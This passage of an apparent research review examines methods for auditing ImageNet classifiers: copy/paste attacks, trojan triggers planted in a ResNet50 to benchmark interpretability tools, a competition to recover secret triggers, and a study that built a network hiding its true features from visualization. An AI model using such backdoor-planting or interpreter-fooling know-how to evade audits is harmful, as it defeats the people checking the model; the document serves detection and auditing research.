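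Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also tried SNAFUE on all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of, including the baseball and the traffic light. They left out the attack that pasted a bee into photographs of traffic lights, because those examples had not produced the intended label. SNAFUE found patches that worked for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the objects people had picked. This partly addresses the worry that people had tried objects until one worked. The earlier attacks were on other classifiers, so at least some of the associations are not specific to one network, though these networks all learned from ImageNet.

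### From clothing to traffic

Casper and colleagues were thinking of a car's camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian, so they chose ten classes of clothing, such as jersey and trench coat, as sources and ten classes, such as streetcar and traffic light, as targets. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did.

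However, 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. This is hard to interpret, because a success on one photograph in 50 is little evidence that the object in the patch mattered. A photograph of a trench coat may well include a street, for example, and covering the coat could be enough to make "street sign" the top label.

Casper and colleagues take the single success in 1,000 as a sign that either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general work poorly when the classes are unrelated. They report the control with real target-class patches only for similar classes, but it would have been useful for unrelated ones too. If a piece of a real fire engine rarely changes the classification from "jersey" to "fire engine", there is little reason to expect a photograph of something else to do it.

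### What the gap between synthetic and natural patches measures

It is tempting to treat the difference in success as the contribution of hidden motifs, since the synthetic patches may contain them and the photographs lack BigGAN's texture. But other things contribute to the difference. Let $s_{\text{syn}}$ be the success rate of the best synthetic patch and $s_{\text{ret}}$ that of the best image the program retrieves. Let $s_{\text{pool}}$ be the rate of the best permitted image anywhere in the pool, and $s_{\text{world}}$ that of the best such photograph anyone could take. Then

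$$s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{ret}} = (s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{world}}) + (s_{\text{world}} - s_{\text{pool}}) + (s_{\text{pool}} - s_{\text{ret}}).$$

The term $s_{\text{pool}} - s_{\text{ret}}$ is the loss from ranking by similarity instead of trying everything in the pool, and $s_{\text{world}} - s_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss from a pool that lacks the right object. Hidden motifs can contribute only to $s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{world}}$, but optimisation also contributes to that term. Each synthetic patch is trained to change the label over 64 rounds of 32 insertions each, which can make a visible feature stronger or purer than it is in any photograph.

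The structure of the classifier suggests how this could happen. A ResNet18 averages its features over all positions in the image and then computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose a patch covers a fraction $\alpha$ of the image, and ignore the fact that neighbouring positions influence each other. The target's lead over the source then changes by roughly

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,(w_t - w_s)^\top (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{covered}}),$$

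where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights for the two labels, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ and $a_{\text{covered}}$ are the average features of the patch and of the area it hides. A photograph whose features point in the same direction as the synthetic patch's, but at half the length, contributes half as much through $a_{\text{patch}}$. Its cosine similarity to the synthetic patch is still a perfect 1. So there can be a gap even when the two patches contain exactly the same mixture of features.

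Success rates also distort the comparison, because a label changes only when the log-odds cross a threshold. Suppose a natural patch adds 3 to the log-odds of the target label against the source label, and a synthetic patch adds 8. If the classes are similar and the log-odds start at −2, both patches change the label. If the classes are unrelated and the log-odds start at −7, the natural patch reaches only −4 and fails, while the synthetic patch reaches +1 and succeeds. The patches differ by 5 in both cases, but only the unrelated classes show a gap in success. The large gap between clothing and traffic is therefore not evidence that hidden motifs matter more for those classes. The average change in log-odds would be a better measure.

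Some of these terms can be measured. Testing every photograph in the pool on a few pairs would measure the loss from retrieval, and a larger pool, such as one built by searching the web, would reduce the loss from missing objects. One could estimate the part due to hidden motifs by removing the fine detail from a synthetic patch, keeping the visible object, and measuring how much of the effect remains.

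### Similarity according to the classifier

Casper and colleagues found that embeddings from the penultimate layer worked better than others. This choice affects how the results should be interpreted, because the final scores depend only on that layer's embedding. Two images with the same embedding therefore get the same scores for all 1,000 labels, however different they look to a person.

This makes the embedding good at finding images that the classifier treats alike, but much less useful for checking what a person sees in a synthetic patch. For example, a patch might show an owl but also contain a hidden texture that the classifier treats like striped fur. The program might then retrieve photographs of striped animals, and these might cause the same error. That would be good evidence that striped animals in photographs cause the error, but no evidence about owls. In general, a successful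 natural patch supports the claim about photographs better than it supports any reading of the synthetic patch that led to it.

Ranking by similarity can also miss images that would work. In one experiment, Casper and colleagues planted four associations in a network and added the exact trigger images to the pool. They report that the program's ten final patches included only two of the four triggers.

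SNAFUE automates the search, but a person still has to decide what the ten final patches have in common. For one attack, from redbone to vizsla (both reddish-brown dogs), several of the images had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. Another attack, from damselfly to dragonfly, returned images with no obvious common theme. They also tried automating this step by captioning the images with one model and summarising the captions with ChatGPT. This method recognised cats and children, but mostly failed when the common feature was a colour or a pattern. Testing whether a proposed feature matters requires further edits to the photographs.

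### Cats in cartons, birds and killer whales

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flaw among their results. The first is dataset bias, where the classifier learns a bad association present in the training photographs. In their examples, cats make it label envelopes as cartons, and young children make it label a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. The second is a failure to learn the right distinction even though the photographs would have allowed it. They say the network has presumably merged different things in its internal representation. For example, black and white birds act like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs.

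The evidence for the cats is unusually good because some of it comes from a method that uses no generator. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) computed how much each internal feature of a classifier contributed to its prediction for each training image in a class, then grouped images with similar contributions. One group in the "carton" class contained photographs of cats sitting in cartons. For these photographs, cat features raised the "carton" confidence of a VGG-16, an older kind of ImageNet classifier.

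Together, the two results make a shortcut from cats to cartons quite likely, because each covers a weakness of the other. Pasting cats into photographs of envelopes tests for a causal effect, but the effect could come from covering part of the envelope, as it could with the traffic light and the bee. Cats also made the ResNet18 label photocopiers as printers, which fits either explanation. Dreyer and colleagues, who studied a different network, show that cats appear with cartons in the training photographs and that a classifier learned the association, but their scores describe how a prediction came about and don't test what happens when the cat is added or removed.

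The merged-representation explanation could be true even if no training photographs of killer whales contain birds, so those photographs can't be used to test it. "Merged" shouldn't be taken too literally, because the classifier must clearly distinguish a bird that passed SNAFUE's filter from a killer whale when the bird is shown alone. Presumably the two share some features, perhaps the black and white markings, that become decisive only in combination with the source photograph.

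The distinction affects the choice of repair. Adding photographs of cats without cartons, and of cartons without cats, to the training set would weaken a correlation in the data. There may be no such correlation with the birds, so training on the combinations that cause the error would be a more promising remedy.

### What the pool and the filter leave out

SNAFUE only retrieves existing images, so it can't invent unnatural ones, but the choice of pool still biases its results. As Casper and colleagues point out, it can't return an object that isn't in the pool. About 60% of their pool comes from ImageNet's validation set and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Most of the candidates therefore come from the same kind of source as the photographs used to train both the classifier and BigGAN, and probably share many of their correlations.

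A search can also return a substitute when the pool has few photographs of the feature of interest. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a search for images that show a misleading feature of a class without the class itself. For "hummingbird", that feature was the hummingbird feeder, but many of the images retrieved from OpenImages, a large public collection of photographs, showed red flowers. The researchers attribute this to the internal feature they were using, which also responds to red flowers, and to the small number of feeder photographs in OpenImages. Someone who saw only the retrieved images might conclude that the classifier relies on flowers, and miss the feeder.

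The "carton" class has another shortcut that SNAFUE is poorly suited to finding. Dreyer and colleagues found that the VGG-16's most characteristic feature for the class was a grey Chinese watermark spread across the whole image. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that when a transparent watermark was added to ImageNet's validation images, models from a ResNet-50 to large foundation models all relied on it as a cue for "carton". SNAFUE pastes opaque squares, which imitate a transparent overlay poorly. And if the pool contains watermarked images, the classifier may well have "carton" among its top ten labels for them, in which case the filter removes them.

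The same problem affects any shortcut strong enough to work without the source object. Casper and colleagues ran into it in their experiment with planted triggers, and had to base the filter on a clean copy of the network to let the triggers through. With an ordinary shortcut, no clean copy is available. The filter also lets through images it should remove. A search for ways to make a hippopotamus look like an Indian elephant returned pictures of African elephants.

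A search can avoid the limits of a fixed pool of photographs by starting with words. *SpurLens* (2025) studies models that take both images and text, and has GPT-4 suggest 32 possible misleading cues for each of 100 ImageNet classes. It then measures how much the models' recognition of an object differs with and without each cue. For tench, a freshwater fish, the strongest cue was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the remaining two, with differences between 5.3 and 22.0 percentage points. A list of words can include a hummingbird feeder even if a collection of photographs has none, but someone must then find photographs to test it. The list is less likely to include a grey watermark on a picture of a cardboard box, unless someone already suspects it.

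## Networks with planted triggers, where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the associations that an ordinary classifier learned. When a search suggests that the classifier associates cats with the label "carton", researchers can gather evidence for or against the idea, but they have no known answer to check it against. A trojan provides one, because whoever planted it knows which feature, called the trigger, sets off the chosen output. If other people recover the trigger, they have found an association that the network really has.

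Casper and colleagues turned this into a benchmark in the same 2023 work in which they used SNAFUE to repeat the known copy/paste attacks.

### How the triggers got into the network

They altered a few of ImageNet's training photographs, then trained a ResNet50 for two more passes over the whole set. This planted twelve trojans, each with a randomly chosen target class, and lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

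Four of the twelve are patch trojans. The researchers pasted a small picture (a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry) into one in every 3,000 images and changed the label. They blurred the edges of the patch so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to a sharp border. Another four are style trojans. For these, the researchers repainted whole photographs in the texture of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The last four are natural-feature trojans, which use unedited images. A detector picked out photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and the researchers changed the labels of about one image in 1,500. The network learned, for example, to label photographs with forks "cicada".

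Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image. The others work only on a particular source class. For example, the green star makes the network classify wallets as orangutans but should not affect how it classifies other objects. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers also added the star to images of other objects and left their labels unchanged.

On validation images, the patch triggers produced the target label 92% to 98% of the time and the style triggers 82% to 100%, but the natural features did so only 31% to 43% of the time.

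The researchers know exactly what they did to the photographs, but less about what the network learned from them. Photographs of forks tend to include plates, and the network may rely on both. A search that returned a plate might have identified part of what the network uses and still count as a failure to find the fork.

### Nine searches of one network

Casper and colleagues then ran nine methods on this network, four of which are forms of feature visualization. Two of the four maximise the score of the target class, and the other two maximise single units in the penultimate layer that raise that score. In each pair, one method builds the image from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier parameterization). The other uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position (a CPPN), which tends to give smoother shapes.

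TABOR, an existing method for recovering trojan triggers, penalises triggers that are too large. The remaining four methods make patches: the older pixel method, the BigGAN attack that perturbs activations inside the generator, a new version that retrains BigGAN to produce a family of patches, and SNAFUE, whose final output is natural images.

A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, they looked at ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Averaging the scores by type of trojan gives these percentages of correct answers:

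| Method | What makes the image | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Mask and pattern | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | Waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Target class, Fourier | Waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | Small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Target class, CPPN | Small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel patches | Pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
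| Perturbed generator | BigGAN | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator | BigGAN, retrained | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | Natural images | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | Mixed | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People chose the right answer less than half of the time with every method, and showing them all nine sets of images was not significantly better than showing the best single set. If a share $k$ of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess evenly, the score is $s = k + (1-k)/8$, so a score of 47% means that about 39% recognised it. But people who can't recognise a trigger don't guess evenly. TABOR's images looked essentially like noise, yet 45% of people matched them to the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the correct option than like the others.

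That also explains why TABOR has the highest average for style triggers, which no method really recovered. Style transfer changes the whole image, and a search that draws a small patch can't do that, although it could still have drawn a piece of jaguar fur.

### What each prior made easy to find

The target network is the same in every row of the table, so the rows show how much the search tool matters. The cleanest comparison is between the two feature visualizations of the target class, which share an objective but build the image differently. The average rises from 12% with one to 37% with the other, and the result for the smiley emoji rises from 12% to 97%.

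Pixel patches and perturbed BigGAN patches make nearly as good a comparison, because the two searches differ mainly in whether they use a generator. Using the generator made almost no difference for the patch trojans (48% without it, 51% with it) but a large one for the natural features (25% without it, 80% with it). The natural triggers were the weaker associations, so their strength can't explain the generator's advantage on them. A more likely reason is that BigGAN learned from photographs that include food and cutlery, and so generates them easily.

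People identified the flat green star trigger 73% of the time from the CPPN images and 63% from the pixel patches, but only 37% and 16% from the two BigGAN methods and 4% from SNAFUE. Someone using only BigGAN would probably have missed this trigger.

It is harder to tell which part of the process the generator helps. For the apple trojan, 1% of people chose correctly from the pixel patches and 61% from patches made by the perturbed generator. Perhaps the pixel patches resembled an apple enough to trigger the classifier but not enough for a person to recognize, and BigGAN made an existing result legible. Or the pixel search may have found a different pattern that makes the classifier output "bucket", the target label. The survey recorded only what people chose, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

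The two BigGAN methods also gave very different results. From the perturbed generator's images, 98% of people identified the fork, compared with 1% from the fine-tuned generator's. The figures were 93% and 10% for the clownfish, and 10% and 69% for the strawberry. Sampling error in the survey is at most about 5 points per score, far too small to explain these gaps. Chance variation in the search could explain some of them, and repeating each search several times would show how much.

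The ranking also depends on the viewer. Casper and colleagues had CLIP, a model that matches images with text, answer the same questions. CLIP did worse than people overall, and the methods ranked in nearly the reverse order. Its average confidence in the correct answer was highest for the Fourier images of the target class, at 21%, and lowest for the perturbed generator, at 6%.

### The competition and its four secret triggers

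The network also contained four more natural-feature trojans that the researchers had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) invited others to find these and to beat the 49% record on the original twelve, and they report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants could use any method but had only one guess per secret trojan, according to the competition's web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, which made the test harder than choosing from eight options.

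The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries identified all four. Yun and colleagues used a modified version of the fine-tuned BigGAN method, which also set a new record on the original twelve. Nicolson used TextCAVs, which converts words into directions in the network's internal activations and measures how strongly the target class responds to each, without generating images. Two other entries found three of the four, and an entrant who used SNAFUE found one.

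Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs kept the words to which the trojaned network was more sensitive than an ordinary ResNet50. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that only the trojaned network had begun to confuse with the target. This comparison is sensible in a competition, but a researcher looking for an ordinary shortcut doesn't have a copy of the network without it, so the perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

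Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry came fourth of four on the original trojans, argued for using as weak a prior as possible, because a strong prior can produce artifacts that look sensible but don't reflect what the network learned. Their method therefore optimises pixels directly, with light penalties on fine patterns. The competition was a poor test of this argument because it scored how well people recognised triggers, and a strong prior helps with that almost by definition.

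### Redrawing a trigger with a diffusion model

The second-place entry, FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), took the opposite approach and added more priors. It first optimises a patch to produce the target label, much like the pixel method, with penalties for resembling the target class. A captioning model then describes the patch, and a diffusion model redraws it, guided by both the original patch and the caption.

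Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, list the captions and the share of people who identified each trigger:

| Trigger | Target label | What the caption describes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | A yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | Albatross | A clownfish in water | 92% |
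| Green star | Orangutan | A green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | Goose | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla | A dog in grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin style | Ice cream | A plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybean style | Ruler | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood grain style | Capuchin | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate | 85% |
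| Apple | Bucket | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

The average is 45%. Most people get the answer right when the caption names the trigger or something close to it, except with the green star. When the caption is wrong, the diffusion model draws a clear picture of the wrong thing.

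A rough comparison with the pixel patches in the earlier benchmark suggests that redrawing can either help or hurt. The score rose from 6% to 76% for the donut and from 3% to 88% for the sandwich. It fell from 49% to 17% for the strawberry, as one would expect if redrawing turned the strawberry into another fruit. But FEUD's first stage also differs from the pixel method. Giving the same survey to people who see only the first-stage patches would show what redrawing contributes.

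A simple model shows why the finished picture is no guide to which of these happened. Suppose one visible property of the trigger has true value $t$, and the search recovers it with noise, as $r = t + \text{noise}$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the diffusion model's prior for that property has mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the best estimate is

$$\hat t = \frac{\tau^2 r + \sigma^2 \mu}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

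$\hat t$ stays close to what the search recovered when there is little noise, but with a lot of noise it is mostly $\mu$, which comes from the diffusion model. The diffusion model produces a sharp image in either case.

Some of the wrong captions describe something related to the trojan's target class. The jaguar trojan's target was the vizsla, a dog breed, and the caption describes a dog. The elephant skin trojan's target was "ice cream", and the caption describes food. The wood grain trojan's target was "capuchin", a monkey, and the caption describes a tree branch. FEUD's penalty discourages pictures of the target, but monkeys often sit on branches, and the network may well have learned that association from ordinary photographs. The captioner may also have described a vague texture as a branch.

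Neither the captioner nor the diffusion model uses the target classifier's output, so the redrawn picture needs to be tested separately. An easy test would be to paste it back into photographs and run the classifier on them. If the classifier no longer gives the target label, the redrawing has lost whatever produced that label.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Every survey question concerned a class with a planted trigger and included that trigger among the options, so the benchmark measures correct identifications but not false reports on clean classes. In a real audit, most classes have no trojan and the auditor has no list of candidates, so false reports can outnumber true ones. Suppose an auditor searches 1,000 classes, 12 of which have a trojan, and names the right trigger for half of those 12. If the auditor also reports a trigger for 10% of the clean classes, the audit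 would produce 6 true reports and about 99 false ones.

TrojAI's results suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. Its teams built detectors that classify whole networks as clean or trojaned. In most of the rounds that Reese and colleagues checked, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were misclassified as trojaned by at least half of the teams. These networks often had more adversarial training than other clean ones.

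Marking an answer wrong can also be misleading. One secret trojan made the network label images of potted plants as "punching bag", and the entrant who used SNAFUE guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. That was not the planted trigger, but the network may also associate boxing gloves with punching bags, because the two often appear in the same photographs. Pasting gloves into other photographs would test this.

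Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than ordinary bugs. Reese and colleagues tested something close to this by running the same patch search on clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. In the trojaned networks, they looked at small patches on the sign that succeeded more than 80% of the time. For sign classes with a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the same wrong label as the trigger, and many looked like it. After they set aside patches that shared a source or target label with a trigger, the two kinds of network were about equally easy to attack. None of the remaining small patches on the sign reached an 80% success rate, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

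In that setting, the naturally occurring weaknesses were real but weaker than the planted ones. The natural-feature trojans in Casper and colleagues' benchmark, at 31% to 43%, are probably a better stand-in for ordinary shortcuts. Even there, the link between forks and "cicada" gives the searcher an advantage, because no photograph of a cicada would suggest a fork. Tagade and Rumbelow had the reverse problem. When they simply maximised the target class's score, the features the network had learned for that class from ordinary photographs tended to crowd out the trojan.

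### The same search on a clean or random network

Comparing clean and trojaned networks can show which pictures come from the search tool, as well as how often the search succeeds. If the search returns the same pictures from both networks, they come from the tool, because the clean network can't have learned the association.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), for methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular refinement, barely changed when the weights became random, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network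 at all. Some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, and although the signs of the values no longer matched, people judging either kind of map by eye could easily have accepted it.

Casper and colleagues later found a similar result with trojans. They tried 16 such methods on images that contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to mark the trigger better than an edge detector did. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the network's output, consistently beat the edge detector.

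The result of a random-weight test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation also passed the test on these images.

Suppose BigGAN patches aimed at "fly" contain coloured balls. If the same search against a network with random weights also produces coloured balls, they come from BigGAN. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the trained network associates balls with flies, because random weights change every gradient the search follows, and almost any search would end somewhere else. A network trained on shuffled labels is a little closer to the attacked network, and a clean network that lacks only the association in question is closer still.

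Even comparison with a perfect clean network doesn't separate entangled features. In the worked example, the generator ties the jaw to the hair with $\rho = 0.9$. If the clean network ignores both and someone plants a trojan that responds to the jaw alone, the slope along hair rises from 0 to 0.9. The comparison proves that the network changed but wrongly identifies hair as the trigger.

One clean network is also not enough, because two clean networks that start from different random weights give somewhat different pictures. To allow for this, *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) uses a set of normal reference networks and counts a visualization as unusual only if it is far from theirs relative to how much theirs differ from one another. By this standard, the visualization methods missed many of the anomalies that the researchers had trained into networks. Testing for an ordinary shortcut this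 way would require reference networks trained on photographs without the suspected correlation, such as ImageNet with the cats removed from the cartons.

Clean networks could also give the survey a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight options. If people saw images from the same search on the clean ResNet50, with the same options, their scores would show how often the prior and the choice of options lead to the right answer without any trojan.

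### Whether a network handles the pictures like photographs

Even if a search depends on the network's training, its pictures could reach a high score by a route that photographs never take. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed that someone can build such a network on purpose. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic visualizations. The circuit passes on the response of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a donut unit when it is synthetic. Feature visualization then shows a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

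They then looked for the same separation in an ordinary Inception-V1. For each class, they compared each layer's activations for a visualization of the class with its activations for photographs. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so a synthetic cat resembled a cat photograph about as little as a photograph of a pizza did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

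Geirhos and colleagues made these images without a generator. A BigGAN patch looks much more like a photograph, so it might do better on this test, but that needs measuring. The test requires only the patch, some photographs of the object it seems to show, and the activations for each.

They also prove a limit on what extreme inputs can reveal. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest output, $f_{\max}$, and its lowest, $f_{\min}$. Predicting the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. For neural networks in general, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every network function there is another with the same two extreme images and outputs on which the rule misses by at least that much. An attack through a generator also returns only images with extreme outputs, so by itself it is subject to the same limit. Pasting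 photographs instead measures the output on the images of interest. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

People may learn less from such pictures than they think. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which would activate a unit more. People were right 67% of the time when they first saw nine synthetic images that strongly activate the unit, and also when they first saw nine such photographs from ImageNet. Without example images they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%.

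This question is harder than the one in the trojan survey, and closer to what an auditor needs to know. Someone can recognise a fork in a patch without being able to predict how the network will respond to a fork half hidden by a napkin. The experiment has limits, since the square had a fixed size and Zimmermann and colleagues tested units of one network, many of which may not respond to anything a person could name. A planted trigger would remove that last difficulty. People could name the trigger from a set of patches, then predict the trojaned network's labels for new photographs with and without it.

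## Failures found with one text-to-image model and repeated on others and on photographs

A planted trigger gives researchers a known answer, but only for a network they have altered. For an ordinary classifier, the closest substitute is a transfer check, which tests whether an association found with generated images also holds on photographs. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) published the counts for such a check in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* and repeated their findings with two other generators.

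### From a wrong label to a sentence

The target classifier is a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and the generator is Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. The researchers give Imagen a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect).", without steering it towards errors. They generate a very large number of images and keep those that the classifier gets badly wrong. An image counts as a failure only if the classifier's three most likely labels include neither the right label nor a close relative of it in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

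A program groups similar failures, and a captioning model called Flamingo describes them in short sentences. The program combines the sentences that best fit a group, and Imagen generates new images from the combined caption. If the classifier fails more often on these images, the program tries single sentences and drops adjectives to find a shorter caption with a similar effect.

Let $y$ be the right label and $z$ the added description. Then $z$ describes a failure if

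$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid z, y)}\,[f(x) \neq y] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid y)}\,[f(x) \neq y].$$

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so each side is an error rate. Replacing $f(x) \neq y$ with $f(x) = \bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is the wrong label of interest, gives the rate of one particular confusion, such as fly with bee. Nobody can sample on demand from $p$, the distribution of real images, so Wiles and colleagues use Imagen's images on both sides.

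This method protects better against hidden motifs than a search over codes. It doesn't optimise fine detail, and only words pass from the failed images to the new ones, so an odd texture in one image disappears unless the words bring it back. But the words can also bring back things they don't mention. For example, when the prompt includes a flower, Imagen may also draw a different insect.

Wiles and colleagues picked three classes at random and chose a wrong label for each by hand:

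| Class | Wrong label | Added sentence | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | The background is green | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly | Bee | It is on a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

They kept generating images until the classifier had given 20 of them the wrong label, which took 9.1 million images for the plain Persian cat. Because each rate is based on only 20 wrong labels, the 497-fold rise for flies could really be anywhere from about 270-fold to 920-fold. Either way, the flower prompt almost certainly makes this classifier label more of Imagen's flies as bees.

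They attribute the fly result to the classifier relying too heavily on the flower, and the crayfish result to its inability to tell which object is the main subject. The crayfish case seems less like a shortcut to me, since a net looks like a chainlink fence.

### Thirty images at a time

To find out whether these failures were specific to Imagen, Wiles and colleagues tried the fly and crayfish prompts on DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, with 30 images per prompt. They then collected 30 photographs for each of four Google Images searches: "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net".

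Fisher's exact test is suited to counts this small. It takes the total number of errors as given and asks how often a random split of the 60 images would be at least as lopsided. For no errors against two, the two-sided value is

$$p = 2 \times \binom{30}{2} \Big/ \binom{60}{2} \approx 0.49.$$

| Images | What the count covers | Plain, of 30 | With context, of 30 | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Flies called bees | 0 | 9 | 0.002 |
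| DALL-E 2 | Crayfish called chainlink fences | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Failures on flies | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Failures on crayfish | 4 | 16 | 0.002 |
| Google Images | Flies called bees | 0 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Google Images | Crayfish called chainlink fences | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |

The effect has the same direction across generators but differs in size. The classifier labelled nine of DALL-E 2's 30 flies with the flower as bees, a rate of 30%, which is about 40 times Imagen's 0.72%. The strict definition of a failure doesn't explain the gap, because a repeat with Imagen that looked only at the top label gave 0.58%. The classifier also got only 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies right, compared with 14 of 30 with the flower, so the flower changed which mistakes the classifier made more than how many.

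Generators can share artifacts, so a failure that repeats across several of them still needs to be tested on photographs. Both photograph tests found more errors with the added context, but neither result is convincing alone. Combined, there were no errors in 60 plain photographs and six in 60 with the added context ($p$ is about 0.03). This is modest evidence that such contexts cause these confusions in general, but it doesn't establish either case individually.

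### How many photographs would be enough

If the plain photographs produce no errors, an equally large group with the added context needs at least six for $p$ to fall below 0.05. To have an 80% chance of seeing six, one should expect about 7.9, so with a true error rate $r$ each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.9}{r}$$

photographs. If the observed 4 in 30 is the true rate for crayfish, that means about 60 per search. For flies, at 2 in 30, it means about 120. If plain photographs of flies also receive the label "bee" 1% of the time, the number rises to about 210.

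The observed rates are very uncertain, since two errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 22%. At Imagen's rates, the check would need about 460 photographs per search for crayfish and 1,100 for flies. But the photographs probably cause errors more often than Imagen's images do, unless Wiles and colleagues counted errors more leniently on the photographs. A true rate of 0.72% would give only a 2% chance of two or more errors in 30.

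Their appendix contains a larger check that deserves more attention. They took 36 other confusions found with Imagen, downloaded the first 100 results from Google Images for each caption, and tested five ResNet50s. In six cases the networks made the expected mistake at least once:

| Confusion | Added context | Imagen, without and with | Photographs, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032%, 7.35% | 1.10%, 10.31% |
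| Chameleon, agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15%, 1.01% | 1.70%, 4.35% |
| Scorpion, crayfish | On a person's hand | 0.0042%, 0.13% | 0.21%, 0.67% |
| Lighthouse, submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041%, 12.5% | 0.38%, 2.68% |
| Jeep, snowplow | Parked in the snow | 0.30%, 17.86% | 5.84%, 21.89% |
| Lighter, candle | With a flame | 5.37%, 41.67% | 0.65%, 2.63% |

All six rates rise on photographs. If the contexts made no difference, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be about 3%. Some of the individual rises mean little. For example, 0.67% is about three errors in 500 classifications, and the five networks classified the same photographs. The jeep's rise, though, is similar on photographs (16 percentage points) and Imagen's images (18 points), while the lighter's is much smaller on photographs (2 points) than on Imagen's images (36 points).

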